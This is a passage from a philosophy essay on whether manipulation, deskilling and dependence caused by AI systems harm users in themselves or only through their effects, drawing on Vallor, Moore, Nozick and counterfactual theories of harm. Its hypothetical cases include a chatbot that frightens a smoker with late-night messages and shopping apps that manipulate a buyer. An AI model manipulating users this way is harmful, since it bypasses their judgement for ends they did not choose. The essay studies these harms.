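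### Arithmetic, diagnosis, writing and moral judgement

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that losing mental arithmetic matters much less than losing control over one's decisions and values, because depending on a tool for one task often leaves people better able to pursue their larger goals. But arithmetic includes more than one skill. A shopper who has forgotten long division loses nothing while she has a phone. She still needs to be able to estimate, so that she knows when to distrust the phone's answer, such as when she has mistyped a price and the total is ten times too high.

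Buijsman and colleagues point out that radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan is going wrong, for example because the patient has stopped holding their breath, but AI systems usually give no comparable warning when they make a mistake. A doctor whose job is to catch those mistakes therefore needs the skill that relying on the system may erode. If a system became so reliable that no doctor could improve on its diagnoses, diagnosis would be like celestial navigation, a skill that better technology has largely replaced. Whether or not that happens, a missed tumour mainly endangers the patient. It is much less clear that a doctor is worse off for having false beliefs about someone else's scan, so showing that deskilling disempowered her doesn't show that it harmed her.

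Whether handing over writing to an AI harms a person depends on what the writing is for. An engineer who lets a chatbot turn her notes into polite emails loses little if she forgets how to phrase them. A student who asks it for an argument may never find out that she doesn't have one, because people often discover what they think by writing. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, draws a similar contrast between using a pocket calculator and using a language model to write one's first academic essay. Handing over personal messages can also be harmful. Sharma and colleagues report that some users sent messages an AI system had drafted and later said "it wasn't me".

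Both works count relying on AI for moral judgement as harmful, but for different reasons. Sharma and colleagues would say that a moral judgement someone has simply taken from a machine isn't authentically her own. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* lists moral cognition among the capacities that AI can't simulate. If that is true, nothing can replace a person's lost moral judgement, which is a strong instrumental reason not to lose it. But the claim about AI may be false. If a system gave better moral advice than most people could give themselves, would someone who stopped using her own judgement have lost anything?

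### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that losing a skill can harm a person in itself. Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* explains her idea of moral deskilling as getting worse at moral decisions through lack of practice. Vallor applies the idea to automated weapons in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). For the sake of argument, she accepts the roboticist Ron Arkin's optimistic view that machines will one day judge better than the best-trained soldiers when to use lethal force, without the soldiers' anger, fear and bias. Soldiers would then stop making these judgements. Vallor argues that there would be "a price to pay" even if civilians suffered no more harm as a result.

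Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues such as honesty and courage by repeatedly doing what they require, rather than being born with them. To act virtuously, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. Moral skill supplies the knowledge. A skilled person may still lack virtue, because she may act well only to protect her reputation, but without the skill even someone who sincerely wants to do right will fail. Soldiers who merely approve a machine's choice of target, perhaps in a fraction of a second, get too little practice to develop the skill.

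Vallor says that moral skills have intrinsic value. She compares them with the skills of artisans, and thinks it would be sad if humans could no longer make beautiful and useful things, even if machines made them all for us. Many people will agree, but her example is about humanity as a whole losing a skill. As long as a few thousand people still weave baskets, the skill survives, and hardly anyone thinks that everyone else's life goes worse for lacking it. The comparison suggests that the world is better with such skills in it, but doesn't show that lacking them is bad for a particular person.

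Vallor's example also allows for several instrumental harms, because it holds only harm to civilians constant. She argues that ideals of military virtue restrain soldiers in battle, protect their psychological integrity and let civilians welcome them home. Soldiers who lost all this would be worse off on any theory of well-being. Her account implies an intrinsic harm only if one adds that virtue is part of a good life for the person who has it, as Aristotle believed.

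Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that removing soldiers from the battlefield would deskill them morally. He objects that Vallor has to treat military virtue as a separate kind that people can learn only in war. Her example of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, an American officer who landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal church. If courage learned in civilian life carries over to war, soldiers who supervise machines may still have it.

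This reply works well for weapons, which automate one kind of decision, and less well for general-purpose assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister, report a colleague or lend money to a friend is giving up practice in the ordinary settings where Thompson learned. But Vallor's later position, in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), seems too strong. It calls support for our moral and intellectual perfectibility the "only acceptable use" of AI. Taken literally, that would condemn a system that only plans routes for bin lorries.

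### Capacities and achievements

Perfectionists can explain why losing a capacity might be bad for the person who loses it. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that core human capacities are part of flourishing, so people with impoverished capacities have impoverished lives. The core capacities are the capacities to know and reason, to form moral and caring relationships, to create, and to exert one's will. She distinguishes them from skills such as hunting, basket-weaving and coding, which people may lose without harm.

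Ferdman can therefore agree with Sharma and colleagues about the navigator. They would disagree about a woman whose assistant keeps her beliefs accurate and carries out her values perfectly while she thinks less and less for herself. She is not disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition as long as the values are still hers, but on Ferdman's view her life has become poorer however well things turn out. This would be a constitutive harm, because reasoning is part of living well and not just a cause of it.

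The distinction between skills and capacities is hard to apply, because people exercise their capacities through particular skills. If coding was the only hard thinking a programmer did, she may lose much of her capacity to reason when she gives it up. If she takes up structural engineering instead, she has probably lost only a skill. An assessor can't tell which she has lost from the task alone. Perfectionists also need to explain why exercising characteristically human capacities is good for people, since some of them, such as the capacity to hold grudges, don't seem good to exercise.

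Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises a more specific perfectionist account from her book *Achievement*. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product, which need not be valuable. Being on top of Everest, for example, has no value in itself, and someone who gets there by helicopter has hardly achieved anything. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for someone with one arm but not for most people. Bradford thinks difficulty matters because overcoming it exercises the will, which she counts as a characteristic human capacity. On this account, a student who gets her essay from a chatbot has hardly achieved anything.

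Difficulty is only a *pro tanto* good, which means other considerations can outweigh it. Bradford accepts that washing clothes by hand would be an achievement, but argues that people usually have better things to do, including more valuable achievements. Someone who lets an AI system take over her bookkeeping therefore loses little if she spends the time on something just as demanding.

Bradford's account of achievement gives little support to the idea that losing a skill is an intrinsic harm. She says that learning to drive is an achievement, but that driving on an ordinary day isn't, because it is no longer difficult. So a driver who forgets how to drive loses no everyday achievement, and she would gain a new one by learning again. If she lets machines do things for her, she loses the effort, whether or not she keeps the skill.

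In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2018) offers a better basis for the claim. She argues that Bradford relies too heavily on the will, and that an achievement can test the limits of any of several human capacities. Sometimes a performance is an achievement partly because the expert does it effortlessly. If so, a pianist who loses her fluency has lost something valuable, even though playing now takes more effort.

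Hirji also adapts an example from Virginia Woolf, in which William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, and writes masterpieces. Judith has to do housework and marry against her will, and manages only some middling sonnets. Bradford's account implies that if Judith struggled more, her achievement has more essential value than William's. Hirji finds this hard to accept, because Judith never got to develop her creative abilities. Bradford could rightly reply that it was remarkable for Judith to write anything at all, but she still missed out on something. The same may be true of people who never develop an ability because a machine does the work.

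### Trading skills, and never forming them

People have always given up some skills to gain others. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory and give pupils only the appearance of wisdom, yet few people now regret the invention of writing. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, thinks this history doesn't settle whether losing skills to AI assistants is harmful. AI assistants may not change our thinking as writing did, and we can dismiss Socrates's warning only because we already know what writing made possible.

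In 1911, the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances as people learn to do more without thinking. He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle. Danaher turns this into an argument for AI assistants, on the grounds that they save mental effort on trivial matters and leave more for important ones. He then sets out Nicholas Carr's objection that relying on machines may weaken our minds until we can no longer think the important thoughts.

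In Danaher's summary, Carr holds that deep thinking is valuable intrinsically, because it gives people a better conscious experience and engagement with life, and instrumentally, because it helps them solve problems. A hedonist would say that only the experience is intrinsically valuable.

The argument from history also assumes that the people who lose one skill gain another. Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) shaped the modern debate about deskilling, argued that industry took skills away from craftsmen while demanding more from managers and engineers. Hovd quotes his remark that "the mass of workers gain nothing" from this. An assessor who weighs gains against losses should check that the same person has both.

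Someone who has lost a skill knows what it was like to have it, so they can judge better than someone who never formed it whether the trade was worthwhile. They may also be able to relearn it. Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, worries about children who get a chatbot to summarise *Twelfth Night* and may never learn to wrestle with Shakespeare. Ferdman's account suggests that they might not mind, because people learn to value a capacity through long practice, usually with a mentor, and those who develop it only shallowly never come to value having mastered it. If harm depends on people's actual desires, these children may not be harmed, but a perfectionist will think their indifference makes the problem worse.

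The trade may also suit one generation better than the next. Rousse and Scapini describe a new kind of expertise in directing AI systems and taking responsibility for the results, but warn that these systems may erode the apprenticeships through which people develop the judgement this requires. A senior lawyer who checks a system's drafts relies on what she learned by writing her own, but her trainee may never write any. Vallor raises the same problem for people who supervise automated weapons, since they can't judge a machine's decisions well unless they have practised making similar ones.

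*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* also appeals to a right to an open future, which philosophers usually understand as a child's right not to have adults close off her options before she can choose for herself. A school that let pupils leave without learning to reason might violate that right. The violation would wrong the pupils, but it would harm them only if their lives went worse as a result.

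### What makes dependence bad

Most dependence is harmless. Danaher leaves his tax returns to an accountant, and nobody thinks people should stop relying on doctors or maps. Bownds (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, reports Appiah's use of the classic example that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and many others. Sharma and colleagues deny that deferring to others is a problem in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents. Perfectionists have a further reason to accept some dependence because, as Ferdman notes, people develop their moral and social capacities partly through relationships in which they depend on others. If depending on an AI system is bad for someone, it must be because of some further feature of her situation.

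The most obvious danger of depending on an app is losing access to it. A company can close the app, change the model behind it or raise the price. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* uses the more dramatic case of an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable electronics over a large area. The user's distress would be bad in itself, but her dependence would be only an instrumental harm, bad because it led to the distress. Most people would also be helpless without electricity, but few conclude that they should learn to live without it. They want a reliable supply and perhaps a generator. If a company could guarantee an app for life, the risk of losing it would no longer be a reason to avoid depending on it.

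Even then, the user would be relying on the company to keep its word. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's choices. A slave with a kind master lacks this freedom even if the master never interferes. Suppose a woman can't get through the evening without her companion app, and the company that owns it can change its personality or price at will. On Pettit's view, she may be unfree even if the company never does either. Deskilling can put workers in a similar position, and Braverman saw it mainly as workers losing control to the owners of capital.

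Domination looks like an intrinsic harm because a person at someone's mercy is dominated even if nothing ever happens to her. More precisely, it would be a constitutive harm if freedom is part of what makes a life go well, since being at someone's mercy is part of being unfree. The best objection is that power over a person seems to make no difference to her life if nobody uses it and she never worries about it or changes her behaviour because of it. Having a kind master may be bad because of the fear and flattery it produces, which are effects, or because the arrangement is unjust, which is a wrong rather than a harm. This seems a strong reason to doubt that unused power is a harm, though it doesn't make the arrangement acceptable.

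A person can also be dependent without being dominated. If the woman ran the same companion on her own laptop, using a downloaded model, she might depend on it just as much without any company having power over her. Regulation, or a right to take her chat history to a competitor, could reduce the company's power without reducing her dependence.

Worries about companion apps are often about relationships rather than power. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, describes a possible shift from using AI for separate tasks to ongoing relationships in which users become attached to it. Buijsman and colleagues mention users of the companion app Replika who said they could no longer take a walk without their chatbot, or had let it replace socialising in person. Friendship is on most objective lists, so losing it may be an intrinsic harm. But the dependence is bad here because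 it causes that loss, so it is an instrumental harm.

The best objection is that the time and attention a person gives to something displace friendships, whether or not she depends on it. A man can neglect his friends for a video game he could give up tomorrow, and someone can depend on a companion app and still see her friends as often as before.

Another approach is a reflective-endorsement test, on which dependence is bad for someone if she would reject it after considering how it arose, what she loses by it and what the alternatives are. A diabetic may hate needing insulin, but given her illness she would choose to keep taking it. The smoker might accept needing the app if it keeps her from smoking, or she might be dismayed to learn how its messages had created that need. Sharma and colleagues come close to this test when they describe disempowerment that people "would regret". But people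 also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, so regret alone is a poor guide.

A desire theory of well-being that gives priority to what a person wants for her life as a whole would count dependence she would reject as an intrinsic harm, because she is living in a way she doesn't want to live. This seems to be the best argument that dependence is bad in itself. It applies only to people who would reject their dependence, so it doesn't imply that relying on insulin is bad in itself.

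The main difficulty with a test of whether people would, on reflection, endorse their dependence is that dependence can affect how they reflect. In EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), a teacher describes students who slide from convenience into dependence too gradually to notice. They can hardly have endorsed a change they didn't notice. Someone who leaves most of her decisions to an AI assistant may also ask it whether she relies on it too much. An assessor can instead ask what she would think if she were well informed and reasoning clearly, but the answer then depends partly on the assessor's idea of clear reasoning. The test can also count harmless reliance as harmful, for example when a man is too proud to endorse his reliance on a hearing aid.

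The table compares the strongest claims about manipulation, deskilling and dependence.

| Behaviour | Strongest intrinsic claim | Strongest instrumental claim | Theory of well-being each claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | A choice that bypasses a person's reasoning is less her own. | She makes worse choices, because the manipulator knows too little about her life or serves other interests. | Intrinsic: an objective list that includes autonomy, or a desire theory if she wants to make up her own mind. Instrumental: any. |
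| **Deskilling** | Losing or never developing a core human capacity is part of living less well. | She can't notice the machine's mistakes or manage without it. | Intrinsic: perfectionism, or an objective list that includes understanding or achievement. Instrumental: any. |
| **Dependence** | She lives with a reliance that she would reject on reflection. | She suffers distress or can't function if the system changes or disappears. | Intrinsic: a desire theory that gives priority to wishes about one's life as a whole. Instrumental: any. |

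## Testing for intrinsic harm by holding everything else equal

Manipulation, deskilling and dependence usually come with other harms. A manipulated person often makes a worse choice, and someone who has lost a skill may need it later. This makes it hard to tell whether people object to the manipulation or the lost skill itself, or only to what tends to follow. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) faced the same difficulty with pleasure, which he thought people fail to distinguish from "its usual accompaniments". He proposed imagining a thing without its accompaniments and asking whether it still seems good or bad.

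### Moore's method of isolation

In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore asks which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe. He wanted to catch the common mistake of thinking that whatever we can't do without must be good in itself. Hardly anyone can live decently without money, for example, but a universe containing only banknotes would be worthless.

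Moore's most famous use of the method compares two worlds. Henry Sidgwick had claimed that no one would think it rational to produce natural beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. In an earlier chapter, *Hedonism*, Moore replied by imagining a world of mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and another that is one heap of filth, neither of which anyone will ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, though he admitted that the example was extreme. The two worlds are a matched pair, meaning two cases that differ only in the feature being tested.

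Moore didn't stick to his verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that later in the same book he allowed that beauty on its own may have no value, and that his *Ethics* (1912) implies that it has none. Since Moore changed his mind about his own example, other people should be cautious about their verdicts on stranger ones.

Manipulation can't exist in absolute isolation, because someone has to be manipulated. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, and he used isolation to exclude its relations to other things from the judgement. Others, such as A. C. Ewing, thought a better theory would let some relations affect intrinsic value. An assessor can avoid this dispute by isolating the whole episode, including the smoker, the chatbot and the decision, so that the relation between them is part of what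 she judges. She can then compare it with an otherwise identical episode without manipulation.

### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of this kind. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a person plugs in for the rest of her life and won't remember doing so. Everyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay behind to look after them.

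Most people say they would refuse. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 first-year students about Nozick's original 1974 version, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Many philosophers concluded that hedonism must be false, since a hedonist should want the more pleasant life whether or not it is real.

But people might refuse only because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested checking this by asking people whether they would *leave* a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard later ran such a test. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent of participants chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, half chose to stay.

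The prison result is weak evidence of bias. Only 24 people took part in that version, and anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, because half the participants turned down an enviable real life. However, leaving the machine could mean losing everyone they knew in it, and De Brigard never tested Nozick's own version on the same groups. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that biases shape these preferences, and now also mentions risk aversion.

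A 2011 comparison by Weijers gives a better idea of how large the bias is. He asked students to decide on behalf of a stranger called Boris. When Boris was offered a permanent place in a machine, 45 of 93 students (48 per cent) thought he should take it. When he had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo, 75 of 124 (60 per cent) thought he should choose the machine. The difference of 12 percentage points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Status quo bias probably affects people's answers, but it doesn't seem to account for most of them.

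Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one, so students who chose the machine may still have thought that reality matters. Rowland (2017) removed this difference in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. In this version, Boris would be equally happy and live equally long either way, and the machine would never fail. Of 81 participants, 73 said he should choose the real life.

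The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good, and says this severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most said in some way that reality matters in itself.

The "freebie problem" is harder to answer. If both lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who is almost sure that only happiness matters should choose it in case she is wrong. Rowland's result may show only that most people think reality *might* matter, which is a much weaker finding than that they think it does.

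People also find it hard to imagine a case exactly as described. Among the students who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's version, 34 per cent seemed to ignore part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Löhr, where 46 per cent of those who preferred reality either ignored part of the description or imagined things that weren't in it, compared with 39 per cent of the other participants who preferred reality.

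### Two smokers

Suppose the smoker in the chatbot example is called Ruth, and another woman, Joan, has the same habit, the same number of children and the same dread of leaving them without a mother. Joan's chatbot gives her accurate odds for a woman of her age and answers her questions. She thinks it over for a fortnight, during which a neighbour's dog makes her sleep as badly as Ruth did, and she quits on the same day as Ruth. A year later the two women are equally healthy, happy and glad they stopped. Is Ruth any worse off than Joan?

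Many people will feel that she is, at least slightly. But the two women still differ in other ways:

- Joan understands what smoking was doing to her, while Ruth mainly knows that she was frightened.
- Joan's trust in her chatbot is well placed, and Ruth's isn't.
- If Joan's daughter starts smoking, Joan can explain why she herself gave up. Ruth can only pass on the fear.
- Late-night messages about her children work on Ruth, so someone could use them again, perhaps to sell her life insurance.

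A sceptic can say that these differences are bad only because of what they may lead to, and that they explain why we feel Ruth is worse off. To answer the sceptic, we have to remove the differences from the example.

Suppose Ruth knew the odds as well as Joan did. If she quit because of the odds, then her chatbot persuaded her, and there is no manipulation left to test. If something else made her quit, she still doesn't understand why she quit unless she also realises how the messages influenced her. But then people who define manipulation as hidden influence would no longer count the messages as manipulation.

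Her ability to explain the choice raises the same problem, because she can't truthfully give the odds as her reason unless they were her reason. We could make the women equal by supposing that Joan has forgotten the figures. This is realistic, but it removes part of what was good about being persuaded.

As for trust, we could suppose that Ruth's chatbot is honest with her about everything else and always will be, so trusting it never harms her. We could also suppose that nobody ever tries to manipulate her again. Neither supposition changes what manipulation is, but both are hard to believe. An app has just found a way to bypass her judgement, and we have to imagine that no company will ever exploit it. A third of the students who chose reality couldn't accept Nozick's machine as he described it, so people will probably have similar trouble here.

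Someone who still feels that Ruth is worse off may therefore be thinking of real manipulators, who come back to manipulate the same person again. They may also be responding to the fact that someone wronged Ruth, which doesn't settle whether her life went worse. Someone who feels no difference may have imagined a case with hardly any manipulation left in it.

Intuitions about the experience machine don't help much with Ruth either, because her children are real, and so was the danger to her lungs. An example from Shelly Kagan is closer to her situation. He imagined a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think he is worse off than a man with the same experiences whose family and colleagues are sincere. But the businessman lacks love and respect, which could explain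 the judgement without reference to manipulation.

Ruth may have more in common with someone who takes a pill that changes how she feels but not what she perceives. When Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with such a pill in a 2018 study, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. People seem to mind distorted feelings less than an unreal world. The comparison is only rough, because the pill would make people happier, while the messages made Ruth miserable for a while.

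Researchers could ask the public about matched pairs like Ruth and Joan, but they would need to choose the question carefully. *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, a study of nudges, gave different groups of people one of two matched descriptions of a programme to improve their decisions. One version of the programme worked on conscious thinking and the other on subconscious thinking. The aim was to find out which programme people would accept. But someone might turn down a programme because she finds it disrespectful, or because she doesn't trust whoever runs it, without believing that it would make her life go worse.

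### A skill that nobody needs

The loss of a skill is easier to isolate from its effects. Suppose two navigators retire after using GPS for thirty years. One can still find her position from the stars, and the other has forgotten how. Neither ever needs to do it again. Removing the effects of losing a skill doesn't change what it is to lose one, so this pair avoids the worst problem with Ruth and Joan.

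The navigator who kept her skill might still enjoy using it on a clear night, or teach it to a grandchild. If we remove those differences too, she has an ability that she never uses and wouldn't miss. Most people will probably find it hard to see what the other navigator has lost. That could mean losing a skill isn't bad in itself. But it could also mean that the value lies in *using* skills, which would fit Ferdman's and Bradford's accounts, and neither navigator uses the skill in this case. A person also can't know that she will never need a skill until her life is over, so anyone who imagines the case may still value the skill in case she needs it.

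### Organic unities

Even a perfectly matched pair could mislead because of Moore's principle of organic unities, which is that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his book, Moore gives the example of being aware of a beautiful object. This seems very valuable, even though the object is worth little if nobody sees it and awareness is often worth little too, as when someone stares at a blank wall.

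The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Moore calculated the value of such wholes. If two parts have values *a* and *b* on their own, and combining them adds a further value *c*, then the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*. Moore thought that punishment worked this way. He held that a person's vice and pain are each bad, but that the two together could be better than the vice alone, because *c* is positive and large enough to outweigh the badness of the pain.

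In Ruth's case, let *a* be the value of being manipulated, *b* the value of quitting, and *c* whatever value the combination adds. For simplicity, suppose that *b* is the same for Joan and that her *a* and *c* are both zero. The two cases then differ in value by *a* + *c*, and we can't tell from comparing them how much of that difference is *a*.

Suppose being manipulated is bad in itself, so *a* is −2. Suppose also that cigarette advertisements manipulated Ruth into smoking when she was fifteen, and that there is something fitting about manipulation also getting her to quit, so *c* is +2. The comparison would then show no difference between the two women, and we would wrongly conclude that manipulation isn't bad in itself. Or suppose *a* is zero, but quitting is less of an achievement for someone whom fear pushed into it, so *c* is −2. Ruth would then come out worse, and we would wrongly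 conclude that manipulation is bad in itself, when only its combination with quitting is. Which of these is true may not matter to an assessor who cares only about Ruth, but it matters to one who wants to apply the verdict to someone else.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

Kagan made a more general objection to matched pairs in *The additive fallacy* (1988). One of his targwas an argument by James Rachels, who in 1975 described two men, each of whom sets out to drown a young cousin. One does it, and the other finds the boy already drowning and stands by until he is dead. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Kagan replied that this inference assumes that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases can't make a difference in any other.

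*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses an example based on Kant, who thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but worse for a vicious one. On this view, someone who compared only virtuous people would wrongly conclude that happiness always makes things better. Whether manipulation is harmful in itself may also vary from case to case. Even if Ruth seems no worse off than Joan, manipulation may still do harm in itself to someone deciding whom to marry.

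Brown thinks that the trouble comes from a careless way of adding up values. The "naive" rule is that the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values:

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*)

If *Y* is the same fact as *X*, this gives *v*(*X*) = 2*v*(*X*), which is possible only if *X* has no value at all. The rule goes wrong because it counts whatever *X* and *Y* have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule adds only the part of *Y* that *X* doesn't already include:

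*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*)

Now let *Q* mean that a woman quits and *M* that someone manipulates her. The difference between Ruth and Joan is:

*v*(*Q* and *M*) − *v*(*Q* and not-*M*) = *v*(not-*Q* or *M*) − *v*(not-*Q* or not-*M*)

"Not-*Q* or *M*" means "if she quits, someone manipulates her". The comparison therefore concerns only women who quit, and we learn nothing from it about those who are manipulated and keep smoking. So we can still hold that values add up, but we can't get a general weight for manipulation from one pair of cases.

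### Using imperfect pairs

Defenders of the method can reply that imperfect evidence can still be useful. If we can't remove a difference, we can reduce it in steps. Suppose someone is certain to try the late-night messages on Ruth again, then likely to, then very unlikely to. If she seems less badly off as the danger shrinks, and hardly worse off than Joan by the end, the danger was probably what bothered us. If she still seems clearly worse off, the sceptic has to explain why.

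The freebie problem also has a partial solution, which is to make choosing Joan mean giving up some happiness. We can give Ruth an extra week of happiness, then a month or a year, and ask whether you would still rather be Joan. Someone who prefers Joan only as a precaution, in case manipulation matters, shouldn't give up much happiness to be her.

Using many different pairs partly answers Kagan. If manipulated voters, patients and students all seem worse off than people who made the same choices for good reasons, the verdict on Ruth is less likely to depend on something peculiar to smoking. Research on the experience machine shows the benefit of varying the cases. De Brigard's reversal of the case seemed to rescue hedonism from Nozick's objection. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure. That would explain why more people stayed in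 the machine to avoid prison than to avoid a life in Monaco, and why nearly everyone chose reality when the two lives were equally happy.

In every pair so far, someone has wronged the manipulated person, so sympathy for her could affect every verdict, and agreement between the pairs would then mean less. It would help to add a third smoker, who quits because she chances on a frightening film late one night when she is tired. As with Daniel and the stranger's face, something bypasses her judgement although nobody is trying to steer her. If she seems as badly off as Ruth, we are probably bothered by the loss of control over her own decision, which could be an intrinsic harm. If Ruth seems worse off, we may be responding to what someone did to her, which could be a wrong without being a harm.

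If manipulated people still seemed worse off after all these checks, an assessor would have a good reason to treat manipulation as bad in itself, though she wouldn't know how much weight to give it in a particular case. If they didn't, she should look for the harm in its effects. She couldn't conclude that a manipulative chatbot is harmless, because its real users can be manipulated again. She also couldn't learn from comparing Ruth with Joan what would have happened to Ruth without the chatbot, including whether Ruth would still be smoking.

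## Choosing a comparison when everyone is affected

To find out whether the chatbot harmed Ruth overall, an assessor has to compare her life with the life she would have had without it. The counterfactual comparative account defines overall harm by this comparison, so that an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. If Ruth would otherwise have gone on smoking, the chatbot benefited her despite the dread it caused. But if a friend's diagnosis would have made her quit that same month anyway, the chatbot harmed her, because its only effect was two bad weeks.

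In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition of harm. It is compatible with any view about intrinsic harm, because each theory of well-being can define "better off" in its own way. Someone who thinks autonomy is part of a good life will count its loss as making Ruth worse off when comparing her two possible lives. But on this account, whether an act is harmful always depends on what would have happened otherwise, which causes trouble when somebody else was about to do the same thing.

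### Two apps and one bad purchase

A shopping app manipulates Tom into paying 100 dollars for a gadget he will never use. If it hadn't, a rival app on his phone would have manipulated him into buying the same gadget an hour later. Tom would have been just as badly off without the first app, so on the counterfactual account it didn't harm him. The rival didn't harm him either, because it did nothing. The account therefore implies that nothing harmed Tom, even though he lost 100 dollars to manipulation.

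Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack made no difference to how long he lived, but it surely harmed him. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Such coincidences are rare, but in a market where most apps manipulate their users, every developer may be able to say truthfully that a competitor would have done the same.

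A defender of the counterfactual account could assess the two apps together, since Tom would have kept his money if neither had existed. But the defender would then be blaming the pair when only one app did anything.

Non-comparative accounts define harm without comparing what happened to an alternative. Elizabeth Harman holds that people harm someone if they cause her pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. In Beckers and colleagues' version of an example from Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm and accidentally breaks it. Betty would have died otherwise, so on the counterfactual account Veronica didn't harm her. Shiffrin says that she did. On a non-comparative account, the broken arm can count as a harm because it is a bad thing to have, even if Veronica was right to pull Betty out. Ruth's dread would likewise be a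 harm even if it saved her life.

Tom's loss is harder for these accounts to explain, because having 100 dollars less isn't a bad state in the way that pain is. Richens and colleagues make this objection with the example of a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's prize, which harms her even though she is still rich. Deskilling raises the same difficulty, since a brilliant translator who becomes merely competent isn't in a bad state either. Harman's definition also relies on the word "cause", and Richens and colleagues argue that nobody can make that word precise without comparing what happened with what would have happened. If the rival app would have caused Tom the same distress, a non-comparative account needs a theory of causation to attribute the harm to the first app.

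### Causes and default outcomes

Beckers and colleagues supply such a theory. Their definition of harm includes a *default utility*, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, they imagine changing the act while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In Tom's case, the rival app sold him nothing because the first app got to him first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first app's manipulation, Tom keeps his 100 dollars. The first app therefore caused his loss, and if the default is that he keeps his money, it harmed him.

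The default also separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by taking "no clubs" as the default, since Robin had no reason to expect any. They think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, if a budgeting app could have warned Tom about the gadget but didn't, it harmed him only if he could expect a warning, perhaps because he was paying for one.

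Whether an act harmed someone depends on the alternatives as well as the default. Beckers and colleagues conclude that if Veronica could only break Betty's arm or let her drown, the rescue didn't harm Betty. If Veronica could have pulled her out unhurt, the rescue did harm Betty, provided the default is being alive with two good arms. The developer of Ruth's chatbot may say that the only alternative to the late-night messages was another year of smoking. Ruth can reply that the chatbot could have given her accurate odds, as Joan's did. If the odds would have persuaded her, and the default is quitting without the dread, then the messages harmed her. The dispute is partly about what would have persuaded Ruth and partly about what she could expect from a health chatbot.

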